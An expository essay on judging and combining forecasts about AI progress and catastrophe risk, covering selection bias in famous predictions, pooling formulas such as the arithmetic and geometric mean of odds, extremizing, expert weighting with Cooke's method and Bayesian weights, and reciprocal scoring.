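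Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who founded a machine-learning company, is a well-known sceptic about language models. In 2025 he predicted that by the end of the year no single AI system would solve more than four tasks from a list he had drawn up for a bet with Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. The tasks included understanding novels and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. Taylor judged Marcus correct, since AI could perhaps do the reading task but nowhere near five tasks. A reader thought the best models could probably do the coding task too, which would still leave Marcus correct.

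Marcus's prediction was clearer than Hinton's or Amodei's because he specified the tasks, the maximum number AI would solve, and the deadline. It was also easier to get right. The deadline was less than a year away, AI had apparently solved none of the tasks when he made the prediction, and he would still be right if it solved as many as four.

In 2025, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners intellectually in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance at about 6%. It uses its own, more precise definition because Anthropic's description was too vague to score.

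### Why these records are weak evidence about groups

This section includes the predictions above because people remember them. If 200 people each publish one bold prediction with a 5% chance of coming true, about ten will be right by luck, and five years later readers may be studying those ten for signs of unusual insight. Kokotajlo's essay had many parts, so luck alone is a poor explanation for its success, but we would also be less likely to hear about it if it had failed. Hinton's statement became famous because it was wrong. His many unremarkable statements about AI don't get such attention, and nobody knows how many were correct.

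Selection also affects which predictions people make. Taylor found that most of the predictions for 2025 she collected overestimated AI progress, and suggested that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive results. The group forecasts mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks. These findings can both be true because a forecasting survey also includes people who expect nothing remarkable and would not have written an essay about it.

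A few selected cases can also support almost any conclusion. Someone who favours strategists can compare Kokotajlo with Hinton. A supporter of technical researchers can instead cite Marcus, and add that Brundage, a strategist, expected AI to be capable of causing a very serious incident in 2025, a prediction Taylor judged probably false. Amodei is a technical researcher by training but now spends much of his time on strategy, so his failed prediction could count against either group.

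Prose predictions rarely include probabilities. Hinton called his five-year claim obvious, which sounds like more than 95%, but in the same speech he also allowed for ten years. A scorer who records the five-year claim at 95% would penalize him with a Brier score of 0.90, while one who records it at 60% would give him 0.36. Someone who makes a bold claim without a number can also take full credit if it comes true and dismiss it as loose talk if it doesn't.

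Early reviews of forecasts also tend to reveal underestimates first, as with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecasts. In August 2026, a forecaster revisited ten predictions about that year in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), five months before they were due. By March, the forecaster had already noticed that a separate estimate, of the length of software task that AI could complete, was too low.

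### What a fair sample would need

A fair comparison would start by choosing people for their work, before anyone looked at their predictions. It might include every researcher who presented at a particular conference in 2020 and every analyst then employed at certain think tanks. Someone would then have to collect all their dated predictions, including dull ones and those in forgotten talks. Judges who didn't know who had made each prediction should decide what it meant and whether it came true.

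Complete records exist for a few forecasters. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next year and grades the previous set. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Grading every set means the publishers can't leave out the failures, though they choose the questions and do the grading themselves. The 48% success rate means little without probabilities, because it would be impressive for unlikely events but poor for things most people already expected.

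Even complete records wouldn't be enough to compare the two groups if they had predicted different things. A strategist who forecasts export controls and a researcher who forecasts benchmark scores can both do badly because they chose hard questions. For a fair comparison, the people on the list would have to give probabilities for the same events at about the same time, as almost happened with the Olympiad.

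They would also need many events. Suppose the difference between the groups' Brier scores has a standard deviation of about 0.2 across questions, and one group's true advantage is 0.03, the superforecasters' margin over the public on ForecastBench. For that advantage to be twice its standard error, the groups would have to answer about (2 × 0.2 / 0.03)², or 178, independent questions. They would need more questions if the forecasts tend to succeed or fail together, as those about different benchmarks do.

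## Formulas for combining probabilities

Scores can't yet show which group deserves more trust, so an official who has to act now needs another way to combine their forecasts. The available formulas give very different answers when the probabilities are small. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, for example, the concerned participants' final median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. If the official weights both groups equally, one common formula gives about 10% and another less than 2%.

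### The arithmetic mean and the median

The arithmetic mean adds up the probabilities and divides by the number of forecasts:

Arithmetic mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Averaging the two groups' forecasts gives (20% + 0.12%) / 2 = 10.06%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) traces this method to a 1961 paper by M. Stone and describes it as the most popular way to combine experts' forecasts. It is simple, and two reviewers of the evidence concluded in 1993 that it seemed to work at least as well as more elaborate methods.

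The higher estimate accounts for almost all of the mean. The sceptics contribute only 0.06 of its 10.06 percentage points, and if they lowered their forecast to 0.001%, the mean would still be just over 10%.

A single mistakenly high forecast can distort the mean. Suppose nine forecasters give an event a 0.1% chance and a tenth types 50% by accident. The mean is then 5.1%, about fifty times the other nine forecasts. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains that errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. A forecast that should be 0.1% can be too low by at most 0.1 percentage points but too high by almost 100, so random errors push the mean towards 50%.

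The median avoids this problem. It is the middle forecast when the forecasts are sorted, or the midpoint of the middle two if there is an even number of them. In the example with the typing mistake, it is 0.1%. With only two forecasts, the median equals the arithmetic mean, so it can't help the official combine two group figures.

The median can mislead when people fall into two camps. If eleven people say 20% and ten say 0.12%, the median is 20%. If one person switches from 20% to 0.12%, the median drops to 0.12%, although the balance of opinion has barely changed.

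### The geometric mean of odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, p / (1 − p). The geometric mean of odds multiplies everyone's odds together and takes the nth root:

Pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The calculation for the two groups has four steps:

1. Convert the probabilities to odds: 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, and 0.0012 / 0.9988 = 0.0012014.
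2. Multiply the odds: 0.25 × 0.0012014 = 0.00030036.
3. Take the square root, because there are two forecasts: 0.01733.
4. Convert back to a probability: 0.01733 / 1.01733 = 0.0170, or about 1.7%.

Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer. The formula uses odds because geometric means of the probabilities themselves would not add up to 100%. They would put the chance of a catastrophe at 1.5% and the chance of no catastrophe at 89.4%, a total of 91%.

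A forecast near zero has a strong effect on this formula, as the table shows. The concerned group's forecast stays at 20% throughout.

| Sceptics' forecast | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 10.06% | 1.70% |
| 0.001% | 10.0005% | 0.16% |
| 0% | 10% | 0% |

When the sceptics move from 0.12% to 0.001%, the geometric result falls by a factor of about 11. If they say zero, the result is zero whatever the concerned group believes. This sensitivity is useful if the sceptics have strong evidence for the lower number, but harmful if they chose it carelessly. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 survey of machine-learning authors for AI Impacts, finds the sensitivity appealing in theory but advises using the geometric method only if extreme forecasts deserve to be taken at face value. It is doubtful that they do for AI catastrophe, since nobody has had feedback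 on whether 0.12% or 0.001% was the better estimate.

The choice between the two means is related to the choice between the Brier and log scores. Suppose the official picks one of the two groups at random and reports its forecast. Reporting the arithmetic mean, 10.06%, instead would improve her expected Brier score by 0.0099 whether or not the catastrophe happens. No other number guarantees as large an improvement, because a higher one would do worse if there were no catastrophe and a lower one would do worse if there were. Under the log score, the best number in this sense is the geometric mean, 1.70%, which improves her expected score by 0.095 either way. The log score is more sensitive to the difference between 0.1% and 0.001%, so an official who thinks that difference matters has a reason to prefer the geometric mean, but this doesn't show that 1.70% is closer to the truth.

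### One correct model or two parts of the evidence

The arithmetic mean is the right formula if one group has the correct model of the world and the official thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right. The rules of probability then give 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.12% = 10.06%. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay defending this method, gives the example of someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and has no idea which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%.

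The geometric mean suits cases in which each group holds part of the evidence, because each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds of an event. If two groups start from the same odds and see the same evidence, they reach the same forecast, and the geometric mean correctly leaves it unchanged. If they see entirely separate evidence, the geometric mean is too cautious, because taking the square root halves the effect of each group's evidence on the log odds.

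The geometric mean also gives the same result whether the official combines the forecasts before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose both groups learn something that they agree is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. Each group doubles its odds, so the pooled odds double too. With the arithmetic mean, the result depends on the order. If the groups update first, the mean of their new forecasts is 16.8%, but if the official updates the original mean of 10.06%, she gets 18.3%.

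The two calculations differ because the weights stayed fixed, not because the arithmetic mean is defective. The concerned group thought the news more likely than the sceptics did, so the official should now give that group slightly more weight. If one of the two models is correct, the concerned group's weight should rise from 50% to 54.5%, and both calculations then give 18.3%.

The arithmetic mean seems the better match for the disagreement in the adversarial collaboration, because the two sides appear to have had conflicting models more than different parts of the same evidence. The medians barely moved over eight weeks of sharing arguments, but the forecasts should have come much closer together if each side had simply lacked facts that the other knew. The participants also still disagreed about where to start and how far to trust theoretical arguments.

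One objection to this conclusion is that people with access to the same information may use different parts of it, as Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) note in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*. Two groups could therefore exchange all their documents and still rely on different evidence.

The other objection is that the sceptics had already considered that they might be wrong. A forecast of 0.12% allows at most a 0.6% chance that the correct probability is 20%. The official raises that chance to 50% by using the arithmetic mean with equal weights, which amounts to ignoring the sceptics' confidence in their own view. That may be reasonable, because nobody has a scored record on questions like this one, but it is a judgement about whom to trust, which the formula can't justify.

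If the official thinks a safety measure's benefit is proportional to the probability of catastrophe, she should be willing to spend about six times as much on it at 10.06% as at 1.7%.

### Extremizing

Extremizing moves a pooled forecast away from 50%, because forecasters who hold different pieces of information should be more confident together than separately. Someone who knows that she is missing information will usually keep her forecast closer to 50%. If many people with different information all say 60%, a person who knew everything they knew could be much more confident. Baron and colleagues use a formula that dates back at least to 1978:

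Extremized forecast = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

The formula multiplies the forecast's log odds by the exponent a, so the forecast moves away from 50% when a is greater than 1 and closer to 50% when a is less than 1.

The right exponent depends on how much information the forecasters share. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar give an example in which someone picks a coin at random from a basket that holds one fair coin and one with two heads. Two forecasters each see the coin land heads, so each gives a probability of 2/3 that it has two heads. If they saw the same flip, the combined forecast should still be 2/3 (an exponent of 1). If they saw different flips, it should be 4/5 (an exponent of 2). The individual forecasts are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to determine the exponent.

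Shared information can even make it right to move the average forecast towards 50%. In an example from Lichtendahl and colleagues, two experts estimate the chance that a borrower will default, and both would say 50% if they had no data. Each then sees how two earlier loans turned out. One sees two defaults and says 75%, while the other sees one default and says 50%, so their average is 62.5%. If they saw four different loans, three defaulted, and the correct combined forecast is 66.7%. But if both experts saw one of the defaulted loans, there were only two defaults among three loans, and the correct forecast is 60%.

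People forecasting the risk of AI catastrophe probably share much of their information. Many who are worried have read the same books and essays, and many sceptics rely on the observation that the world usually changes slowly. A hundred strategists who all accept one argument provide little more evidence than a few would. Extremizing their combined forecast as if each had separate evidence would count that argument many times.

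Extremizing can also push a forecast in the wrong direction. With an exponent of 2.5, which Baron and colleagues use to illustrate their formula, the concerned group's 20% becomes 3%. Yet the arguments shared within that group are mostly reasons to think the danger is higher than people would otherwise suppose. The same exponent turns the geometric mean, 1.7%, into about 0.004%, which is about thirty times lower than even the sceptics' forecast.

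This happens because the formula measures extremeness from 50%. Lichtendahl and colleagues argue that forecasters should measure it from the base rate, the probability they would give before seeing specific evidence. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% forecast, although it is closer to 50%. If the official began with a 1% chance of AI catastrophe, applying the exponent of 2.5 to the distance from 1%, measured in log odds, would raise the pooled 1.7% to about 3.7%. Extremizing could therefore raise or lower her forecast depending on the starting probability, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate that probability.

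### Tests on resolved questions

In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested several formulas on geopolitical forecasts from more than 1,300 people. The extremized geometric mean of odds was the most accurate, and the unextremized version beat both the arithmetic mean and the median.

In an informal comparison on 847 resolved yes-or-no Metaculus questions, the ordinary formulas ranked in the same order, but extremizing did less well. These scores (lower is better) don't give extra weight to recent forecasts.

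| Formula | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Geometric mean of odds, exponent 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.430 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.438 |

A smaller exponent of 1.5 did better than no extremizing on a set of more recent questions, but the analyst picked it after seeing that 2.5 had failed. Metaculus forecasters were clearly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so an exponent that suits old questions may be too large for new ones. Baron and colleagues found cases where the best exponent was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were too extreme. On Metaculus, giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the formula, improving the Brier score of the geometric mean from 0.130 to 0.116.

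*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) used data from the Good Judgment Project to examine why pooling forecasts helps. It separated forecasters' errors into consistent bias, random noise and missing information. Simple averaging helped almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduced bias and made better use of information scattered among the forecasters. Simple averages and medians treat disagreement as noise, so they can lose information that only a few people have. For example, if a handful of technical researchers know about an unpublished result, their forecasts may not change the median of a large survey.

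These tests provide little evidence on how to combine forecasts of 20% and 0.12%. Their questions closed fairly soon (within 180 days in the study of why pooling helps), and the choice of formula makes little difference when forecasts are moderate. For example, the arithmetic mean of 30% and 60% is 45%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 44.5%.

Lichtendahl and colleagues tested their own method on rarer events: loan defaults (base rate 8.5%) and faulty used cars (12.3%). It was more accurate than existing methods, but the forecasts came from statistical models rather than people, and the base rates came from at least tens of thousands of past cases.

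### Pooling people or pooling groups

If the official combines every individual forecast at once, the group with the most people largely decides the result. Suppose she has 100 forecasts, and everyone in the concerned group says 20% while every sceptic says 0.12%. The table compares pooling all 100 forecasts at once with pooling each group separately and then weighting the two groups equally.

| Formula | 10 concerned, 90 sceptics | 90 concerned, 10 sceptics | Groups first, either case |
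|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.1% | 18.0% | 10.06% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.20% | 12.8% | 1.70% |
| Median | 0.12% | 20% | 10.06% |

The first two columns use the same opinions, and their results differ only because different numbers of people from each group took part. Those numbers often depend on who had a mailing list or offered a payment. Merging the 1,580 respondents in AI Impacts' latest survey with the 59 from the Summit on Existential Security would create a sample that was 96% machine-learning authors.

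Pooling within groups first also limits the effect of shared arguments, because ninety people who believe the same thing for the same reason count as one group rather than ninety separate sources. The official can also use a different formula at each stage. A median within each group reduces the influence of careless answers, and an arithmetic mean between groups allows for the possibility that either group has the right model.

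Combining forecasts within each group first, and then across groups, can give a few people a lot of influence. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' 25% forecast for explosive economic growth came from five people, but with this method it would count as much as the forecast of dozens of superforecasters. A larger sample reduces noise, so combining everyone at once is better if the members of the two groups have similar knowledge and views.

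The result also depends on how the official groups the participants. If she split the concerned participants into technical researchers and strategists, and both groups still said 20%, she would be averaging three forecasts instead of two. The arithmetic mean would rise from 10.06% to 13.4%, and the geometric mean of odds from 1.7% to 4.0%. She can avoid this by choosing the groups before she sees their forecasts, but she would still have to decide how much weight to give each group.

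### Combining timelines

A timeline forecast is a curve that gives a probability for each year. To combine two curves, an analyst can average the probabilities for each year or average the years at which the curves reach each probability.

These methods can produce very different forecasts. Suppose one forecaster is certain that human-level AI will arrive between 2028 and 2032, and another is certain that it will arrive between 2098 and 2102. Averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance by 2032 and no further increase until 2098. Averaging their years gives an arrival date between 2063 and 2067, which both forecasters consider impossible.

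Averaging years also fails when a few people give enormous numbers. In the 2023 survey, some respondents estimated how many years it would take for full automation of labour to become 50% likely. Their median answer was 70 years, but Adamczewski's analysis for AI Impacts found a mean of about 784,000 years.

Grace and colleagues averaged probabilities instead. They fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers, then took the arithmetic mean of the curves for each year. This gave their dates of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour.

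Adamczewski's reanalysis, which AI Impacts published in December 2024, made two main changes to the calculation. He used the median instead of the mean, and he combined the answers about machine intelligence with those about full automation, because he considers them two versions of the same question. He also used curves that fit each respondent's answers exactly, but this had little effect on the pooled result. The table shows when each pooled forecast reaches a given probability.

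| Question and formula | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, arithmetic mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, arithmetic mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His table gives 2110 for full automation, six years earlier than the date Grace and colleagues published.

Almost all of the 26-year difference between 2047 and 2073 comes from combining the questions rather than from using the median. When Adamczewski analysed each question separately, his methods gave nearly the same 50% year as the original ones. The median has a larger effect on the rest of the curve. It gives later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones, so the forecast looks more confident. The mean doesn't reach 80% for full automation until 2843 because a substantial minority of respondents gave it a low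 probability of happening even centuries from now.

The combined date also depends on the weight given to each question. The machine-intelligence question had 1,714 respondents and the full-automation question had 774, so simply merging the answers would have given the machine-intelligence question 69% of the weight. Adamczewski sampled repeatedly from the smaller set until the two had equal weight, which is a form of pooling by group.

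He couldn't use the geometric mean of odds because, for almost any year, many respondents' curves were so close to 0% or 100% that they forced the pooled result to one of those extremes. He tried limiting how extreme each forecast could be, and the geometric mean roughly matched the arithmetic mean when he raised every forecast below 10% to 10% and lowered every forecast above 90% to 90%. He thought this limit was too strict, because the survey had asked some respondents for the years at which they would give probabilities of 10% and 90%.

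Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean. He chose the median partly because it gives the same curve whether he combines probabilities or years. But when opinion splits into two camps, a modest change in who answers can move the median a long way. Opinion split this way for 2080 and 2100, with one large cluster of respondents thinking full automation by then almost impossible and another thinking it almost certain.

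He recommends a single combined result because readers tend to repeat only one of the two dates. He checked 20 articles that cited the survey. Seven reported at least one date. Six of those gave only the earlier date, for machine intelligence, and the seventh gave both. A combined date of 2073 makes selective reporting harder, but it also hides how much respondents' answers depended on which question they received.

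## How much weight each group should get

Any pooling formula can give one group's forecast more weight than another's. In the 2022 tournament, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. If the official gives the experts a weight of w in an arithmetic mean, the pooled forecast is w × 3% + (1 − w) × 0.38%. Moving ten percentage points of weight to the experts raises it by about 0.26 percentage points. The AI experts were probably a mix of technical researchers and strategists, so the official can't use their record to decide how to divide weight between those two groups, but the same methods would apply.

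### Equal weights

Economists have long known that a simple average of forecasts is hard to beat. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes a 2004 study by James Stock and Mark Watson, who found that the best weights often depended little or not at all on past accuracy. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, because giving more weight to better forecasters ought to help.

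The usual explanation for why equal weights often do better than estimated ones is that errors in the estimates reduce accuracy more than the weighting improves it. Suppose two groups make independent errors, and one group's average squared error is 20% larger than the other's. The best weights are 54.5% and 45.5%, and they reduce the expected squared error by less than 1% compared with equal weights. If an analyst estimates the weights from four resolved questions, and the errors are normally distributed, the estimate has only about a 14% chance of being closer to the best weights than an equal split. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes the same problem in real forecasting, where estimated weights are often further from the best ones than equal weights are.

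The tournament has only four scored questions about AI performance. *The forecasting proficiency test*, an essay by a participant in the original Good Judgment Project, says it takes about 100 questions to tell accurate forecasters from lucky ones. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) argues that when nobody knows who will do better, it is reasonable to assume everyone will do equally well.

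However, *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, notes that this explanation works only if the best weights would not improve the forecast much. If one group is far more accurate than the other, equal weights make the forecast much worse than it could be. The tournament's two estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of eight, so weighting them equally could give the official a much less accurate forecast, but she doesn't have a long enough record to know which group should get more weight.

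### Cooke's method

The best-known way to weight experts by performance comes from Roger Cooke, a mathematician who developed it at Delft in the 1980s. Analysts have used it for questions about nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, describe the procedure:

1. An analyst writes calibration questions from the experts' own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst knows them or will learn them later.
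2. For each quantity, every expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. The experts do the same for the questions that the analyst really wants answered.
3. The analyst counts how many true answers fall below the 5th percentile, between the 5th percentile and the median, between the median and the 95th percentile, and above the 95th percentile. For a calibrated expert, the expected shares are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that a calibrated person would miss these shares by at least as much through bad luck.
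4. The analyst scores how informative each expert's ranges are. Narrower ranges score higher.
5. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight. Experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight, and the analyst picks the cutoff that gives the pooled forecast the best score.
6. The pooled forecast is the weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' probability distributions.

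Statistical accuracy usually affects an expert's weight far more than informativeness does. Suppose two experts answer ten calibration questions. For the first, 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers fall in the four ranges, which gives a statistical accuracy score of about 0.83. The second is overconfident, with 3, 2, 2 and 3, and scores about 0.002. The overconfident expert's ranges would have to be hundreds of times more informative to get the same weight.

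Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 studies conducted between 2006 and 2015. Because the true answers to the most important questions were rarely available, they calculated weights from 80% of each study's calibration questions and scored the pooled forecast on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports that they did so in 42 of 49. The performance-weighted forecasts were slightly less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, but much more informative.

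Cooke and his colleagues also tested whether differences between experts were just luck by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. By luck alone, the real panel's average statistical accuracy should have beaten 95% of the shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. About three-quarters of the 530 experts failed the calibration test at the usual 5% level, so an equally weighted panel typically includes many people who are poor at stating their uncertainty.

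Most of the practical benefit may come from asking experts for ranges rather than from weighting them. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' medians gave errors about 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did, and about 1.46 times as large as pooling their full distributions with equal weights. By that measure, equal-weight pooling achieved most of the improvement without using the experts' scores.

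Critics have questioned whether the weights work on new questions. Robert Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in only 9 of the 14 studies he examined, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng later found a significant advantage in 28 studies but no significant advantage in 40.

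Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time biases the test against performance weights. In their example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pooled chance of tails drops from 50% to 32%. The analyst then scores this forecast on the tail that was removed. The objection is sound, but it also shows how much one observation can change the weights. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, seven experts' weights ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which 13 of the questions the analysts used. Cooke also co-wrote both validation papers, so independent tests would be more convincing.

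Cooke's method is attractive for AI partly because it scores individuals. Technical researchers and strategists could answer the same calibration questions, and the analyst could weight each person without deciding which profession forecasts better. However, it is hard to find calibration questions that resemble a question about catastrophe.

### Bayesian weights on the four AI questions

Bayesian weights use the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened. The official starts with odds that express how much she trusts one group compared with the other, then multiplies by a ratio for each resolved question:

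New odds = prior odds × (experts' probability / superforecasters' probability) × …

Suppose she trusts the two groups equally, so her prior odds are 1 to 1. The table applies the formula to the probabilities that the Forecasting Research Institute published for the tournament's four AI questions.

| AI result | Ratio of domain experts' to superforecasters' probability | Odds for the experts so far |
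|---|---|---|
| MATH | 2.3 | 2.3 to 1 |
| MMLU | 3.5 | 8 to 1 |
| QuALITY | 2.2 | 17 to 1 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 3.7 | 65 to 1 |

Odds of 65 to 1 give the experts 98.5% of the weight, but this treats the four questions as independent tests, when all four results depended on the same rapid progress in language models. If the four count as a single question, a reasonable ratio is the geometric mean of the four questions' ratios, which is 2.8, or roughly 3 to 1.

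| Treatment of the four questions | Experts' weight | Pooled chance of extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored (equal weights) | 50% | 1.7% |
| One question | 75% | 2.3% |
| Four independent questions | 98.5% | 3.0% |

The 3-to-1 odds are much easier to defend, but they still depend on the prior. An official who started with odds of 3 to 1 for the superforecasters, because of their record on geopolitical questions, would now give the two groups equal weight. The odds also depend on which questions are counted, since the groups roughly tied over all 38.

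Bayesian weights also compare only the groups that took part, so the high odds for the experts don't mean their forecasts were good. Someone who had given each of the four results a 60% chance would have beaten the experts by about 65 to 1, the same margin by which the experts beat the superforecasters.

### From benchmarks to catastrophe

The pooled figures above depend on the assumption that a group that forecasts benchmarks better also forecasts extinction better. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021), a guide to Cooke's method, advises analysts to choose calibration questions from the same subject as the main question and ask them in the same format. Hanea and Nane see no reason to expect skill at one kind of task to carry over to another. For example, they cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be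 worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

By this standard, a question about a test score is very different from one about extinction, because none of the four benchmarks measured deployment, government action or human control. In the tournament, short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk.

The later survey of tournament participants allows a rough test of how much this matters. AI experts' median forecasts were 20% for artificial general intelligence by 2070 and 6% for extinction by 2100 if it arrived by 2070. Superforecasters' medians were 13% and 1%. The official can apply the 3-to-1 odds to the arrival forecast alone or to both forecasts.

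| Experts' weight on arrival | Experts' weight on danger | Pooled arrival | Pooled danger | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 16.5% | 3.5% | 0.58% |
| 75% | 50% | 18.25% | 3.5% | 0.64% |
| 75% | 75% | 18.25% | 4.75% | 0.87% |

The benchmark results raise the estimate by about a tenth if the official applies them only to the arrival forecast, and by half if the official applies them to the danger forecast too. Even if the official relied entirely on the experts for arrival and weighted the groups equally on danger, the product would be only 0.70%. The products leave out AI that arrives after 2070, but they show that the main question is whether a group's accuracy about capabilities should affect its weight on danger at all.

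There is some case for carrying over part of the weight to forecasts of danger. The superforecasters may have missed the benchmark results because they assumed that change is usually slow, and many sceptics give the same reason for doubting that AI will cause a catastrophe. If that assumption is wrong, it would affect both forecasts. But virologists, who knew more than superforecasters about laboratory work, seem to have been worse at predicting how much AI would help novices do it. An official who thinks that half of the evidence carries over could use the square root of the 3-to-1 odds when combining forecasts of danger, which gives the experts a weight of about 63%.

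### Splitting the question by expertise

The official could also split the catastrophe question into parts and weight the groups differently on each. Karger and colleagues give an illustrative tree that runs from AI's skill at software engineering in 2030, through economic growth by 2045, to an existential catastrophe by 2070. In their example, if AI is strong at software engineering, the chance of annual growth above 15% rises from 10% to 45%. The chance of catastrophe ranges from 1% to 20%, depending on the branch.

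A useful approach might split the risk into three questions: whether developers build sufficiently capable AI, whether institutions fail to restrict it in time, and whether people then lose control with catastrophic results. Technical researchers get more weight on the first question, strategists get more on the second, and the two groups get equal weight on the third because it needs both kinds of knowledge. The figures below are invented.

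| Step, assuming the earlier steps happen | Technical researchers | Strategists | Technical researchers' weight | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable AI by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 75% | 65% |
| Institutions fail to restrict it | 30% | 50% | 25% | 45% |
| Catastrophic loss of control | 10% | 20% | 50% | 15% |
| **All three** | **1.8%** | **8%** | | **4.4%** |

Averaging the two groups' final answers equally would give 4.9%, so the split makes little difference here. It is mainly useful for showing where the groups disagree.

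Errors multiply along the chain. If each pooled figure is 1.5 times too high, the correct values are about 43%, 30% and 10%, which give 1.3%, so the estimate is 3.4 times too high. If the errors are independent and each is typically a factor of 1.5 in either direction, some will cancel out, but the final answer will still typically be off by a factor of about 2. A chain can also make the total too low by leaving out routes to catastrophe, such as a war fought with AI weapons that remain under human control.

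Each forecaster must also assume the earlier steps have happened. A strategist who thinks today's governments are slow to regulate AI might expect a faster response if machines had already replaced most workers. The second figure would then be too high if the strategist based it on today's governments.

The weights should be based on evidence. On the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, computer scientists and policy experts gave similar forecasts of AI progress, so shifting weight between them on capability questions may hardly change the combined forecast. Strategists probably know more about institutions, but earlier studies found that political experts often predict no better than simple rules. Giving strategists 75% of the weight on the step about institutions is therefore a guess about whose knowledge is useful, and no scored forecasts support it yet.

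### Reciprocal scoring

The later steps of the chain have no known outcomes, so researchers can't use ordinary scores to set weights for them. A possible substitute is reciprocal scoring, in which teams predict each other's forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose paying each forecaster according to the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median. As Scott Alexander explains in *Mantic Monday 11/15*, if forecasters all expect each other to aim for accuracy, they can best match each other's forecasts by giving the most accurate answer they can.

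Karger and colleagues tested this with 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases, for the end of June 2021. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first group could win prizes for accuracy, measured with a Brier-type score, and the second could win prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. The researchers told the third group that nobody would score its forecasts.

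On the main measure, the median participant's error was below the unscored group's average by 0.53 standard deviations with ordinary scoring, 0.52 with reciprocal scoring, and 0.34 with no scoring. The difference between the two scoring methods could easily have been due to chance. On a second measure, which used participants' full ranges, ordinary scoring did slightly better than reciprocal scoring (0.61 against 0.51).

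This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can encourage accurate forecasts about the near future. But the questions closed within a month, and participants were trying to match superforecasters who were more accurate than they were. The experiment couldn't show what happens when the superforecasters are badly wrong.

A second study came closer to that situation. In August 2020, two separate teams of skilled forecasters estimated how various policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000 deaths, and almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

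The most serious objection to reciprocal scoring is that it can reward conformity. If a technical researcher believes the risk of catastrophe is 20% but expects the other team's median to be 1%, she should answer 1% to win the prize. Karger and colleagues argue that this problem shrinks if she knows the other team is skilled and well calibrated. Their theory assumes that hard-working forecasters expect others who work hard to reach the same answer. That assumption fails for AI catastrophe, since the groups' forecasts were still far apart after months of argument in the tournament.

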